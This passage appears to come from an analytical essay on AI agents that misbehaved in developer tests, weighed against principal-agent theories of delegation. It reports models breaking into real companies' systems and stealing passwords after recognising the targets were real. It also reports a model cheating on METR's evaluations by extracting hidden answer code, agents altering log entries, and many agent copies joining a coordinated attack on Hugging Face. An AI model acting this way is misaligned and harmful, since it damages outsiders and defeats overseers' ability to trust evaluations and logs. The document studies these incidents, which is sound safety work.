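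The three models behaved differently once they saw signs that the systems were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognized in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, and did not stop in any of them. It took passwords and gained access to several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. It had reasoned early on that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then talked itself back into believing in the simulation.
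- An internal research model, the newest, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Hanson would expect this order if more capable agents are also better agents. Anthropic says the pattern fits that idea but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. The models faced different scenarios, so the newest may just have seen clearer evidence.

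### Whether the score can be trusted

A principal that can't watch its agent depends on some measure of the result. METR (2026) tried to measure how long a programming task GPT-5.6 Sol could handle. Its usual measure is the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. METR found that the model cheated more than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one case, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

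| How METR treats detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

The largest estimate is at least 24 times the smallest, and METR, the outside examiner, considers none of them robust. It judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals, but it had to base this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI, the developer, had shared.

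These estimates of what an agent can do differ too much for anyone to work out what share of its value is lost to cheating. That makes it hard to test Hanson's rule that losses grow roughly in proportion to value.

METR nevertheless found it reassuring that the model cheated openly and that OpenAI reported its misconduct, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR would worry more if later models seemed to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. For example, if one model cheats on 20% of tasks and its examiners catch 90% of the cases, while its successor cheats on 40% and they catch 10%, the detected rate falls from 18% to 4% although the true rate has doubled.

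OpenAI's agents tried to falsify the record. Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in about 7% of the transcripts they studied. The alterations all appear to have been small trials. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different runs or logs, but an outsider can't tell.

### Whether principals withdraw

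Carlier and Davidson expected people in this situation to "promptly realise and stop using AIs."

Both companies were slow to realize what was happening. OpenAI stopped the tests 69 days after the agents' first note, and the earliest breach by Anthropic's models happened in April, about three months before the company looked. Two of the three organizations that the models broke into had noticed nothing when Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

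Both companies acted within days of learning what had happened. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. OpenAI ended all training and use of the research model on 25 July, five days after it made the connection.

OpenAI also stopped training and running models derived from that one, and OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) reports a temporary halt in training at Anthropic. OpenAI's decision only weakly supports Carlier and Davidson's premise, because the company gave up nothing it was selling. Only a few of its staff used the research model, and OpenAI had never meant to release it.

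Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic stopped using AI agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack, was still available to the public when Wijk and colleagues published their findings in late August. In a report published the same day, OpenAI mentions its next model, Astra, and describes plans to have its models search its systems for weaknesses. Anthropic also kept its public models available, and wrote that those models' safeguards would have blocked what happened in its tests.

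Customers had little reason to leave, since OpenAI says the incident did not affect their data or its products. The harm fell on Hugging Face, on users of two other online services, and on the organizations that Anthropic's models reached. None of them had delegated anything to these agents, so they had no contract to end. The developer could stop the tests but bore only part of the harm, and the basic contract model leaves out harm to outsiders. Carlier and Davidson's premise may therefore hold for a customer cheated by its own agent without protecting anyone else.

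People sometimes also use an agent despite its known misconduct because it is useful. Wijk and colleagues had six days to study more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol analyze them, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They found errors in its work and couldn't rule out that it had misled them, but the investigation would have been infeasible in that time without AI help.

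### Faulty tests or faulty agents

Both companies can argue that the tests were more at fault than the agents. OpenAI calls the break-in an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. In its preliminary experiments, agents attacked systems outside their task over a hundred times less often when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. OpenAI also says its new monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Anthropic considers its cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and saw no model pursuing a goal of its own. An employee of Hugging Face, the injured party, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things." On this reading, the developers found a fault, repaired it and published the details, much as Hanson expects of organizations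 that test and monitor what they run.

This explanation fits Anthropic's cases better than OpenAI's. Anthropic gave its agents false information, although Opus 4.7 carried on after it had recognized the truth. OpenAI's agents had correct instructions and broke them. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognized the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined anyway, though at least one refused. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident "a major warning shot." According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that it was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

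Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed that its fixes work. OpenAI limited the investigators mostly to events between 7 and 13 July, and excluded from their review how the behavior arose in training and whether the planned fixes would be effective. Some of the fixes were unfinished in late August, when OpenAI was still developing a tool to let its staff find and halt suspicious tests anywhere in the company.

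### Counts, wealth and scale

No one has published a count of such incidents across all uses of AI agents. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, come from one kind of test at one company. The number of runs is also a poor measure of harm, since a single run of Mythos 5 reached 15 systems. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler advised its clients that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern."

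None of these reports describes an AI agent building up wealth of its own. In the closest case, Mythos 5 needed a phone number to open an account and tried several ways of getting money to pay for one, all of which failed. The money was for its task, and the agent found a free alternative.

OpenAI's agents did accumulate passwords and tools, which they pooled on the shared server. On 19 July, agents running on a different model regained control of the server with keys that earlier agents had left there. Carlier and Davidson had noted that AI systems that people switch off after each use can't carry a gain forward, but these gains outlasted the agents that made them because they were in shared storage. The passwords and tools were useful only for breaking into things, though, and OpenAI could erase them.

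The losses were also far smaller than those Christiano described. He feared that society would reach a point where it could not recover if many automated systems failed together. The July attack was a small failure of that kind. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at its height quickly joined in, and nearly all were copies of one model. But OpenAI could still delete the accounts the agents had created, rebuild its systems and shut the model down. Hugging Face had discovered the intrusion on its own and had already replaced two of the stolen passwords when OpenAI contacted it.
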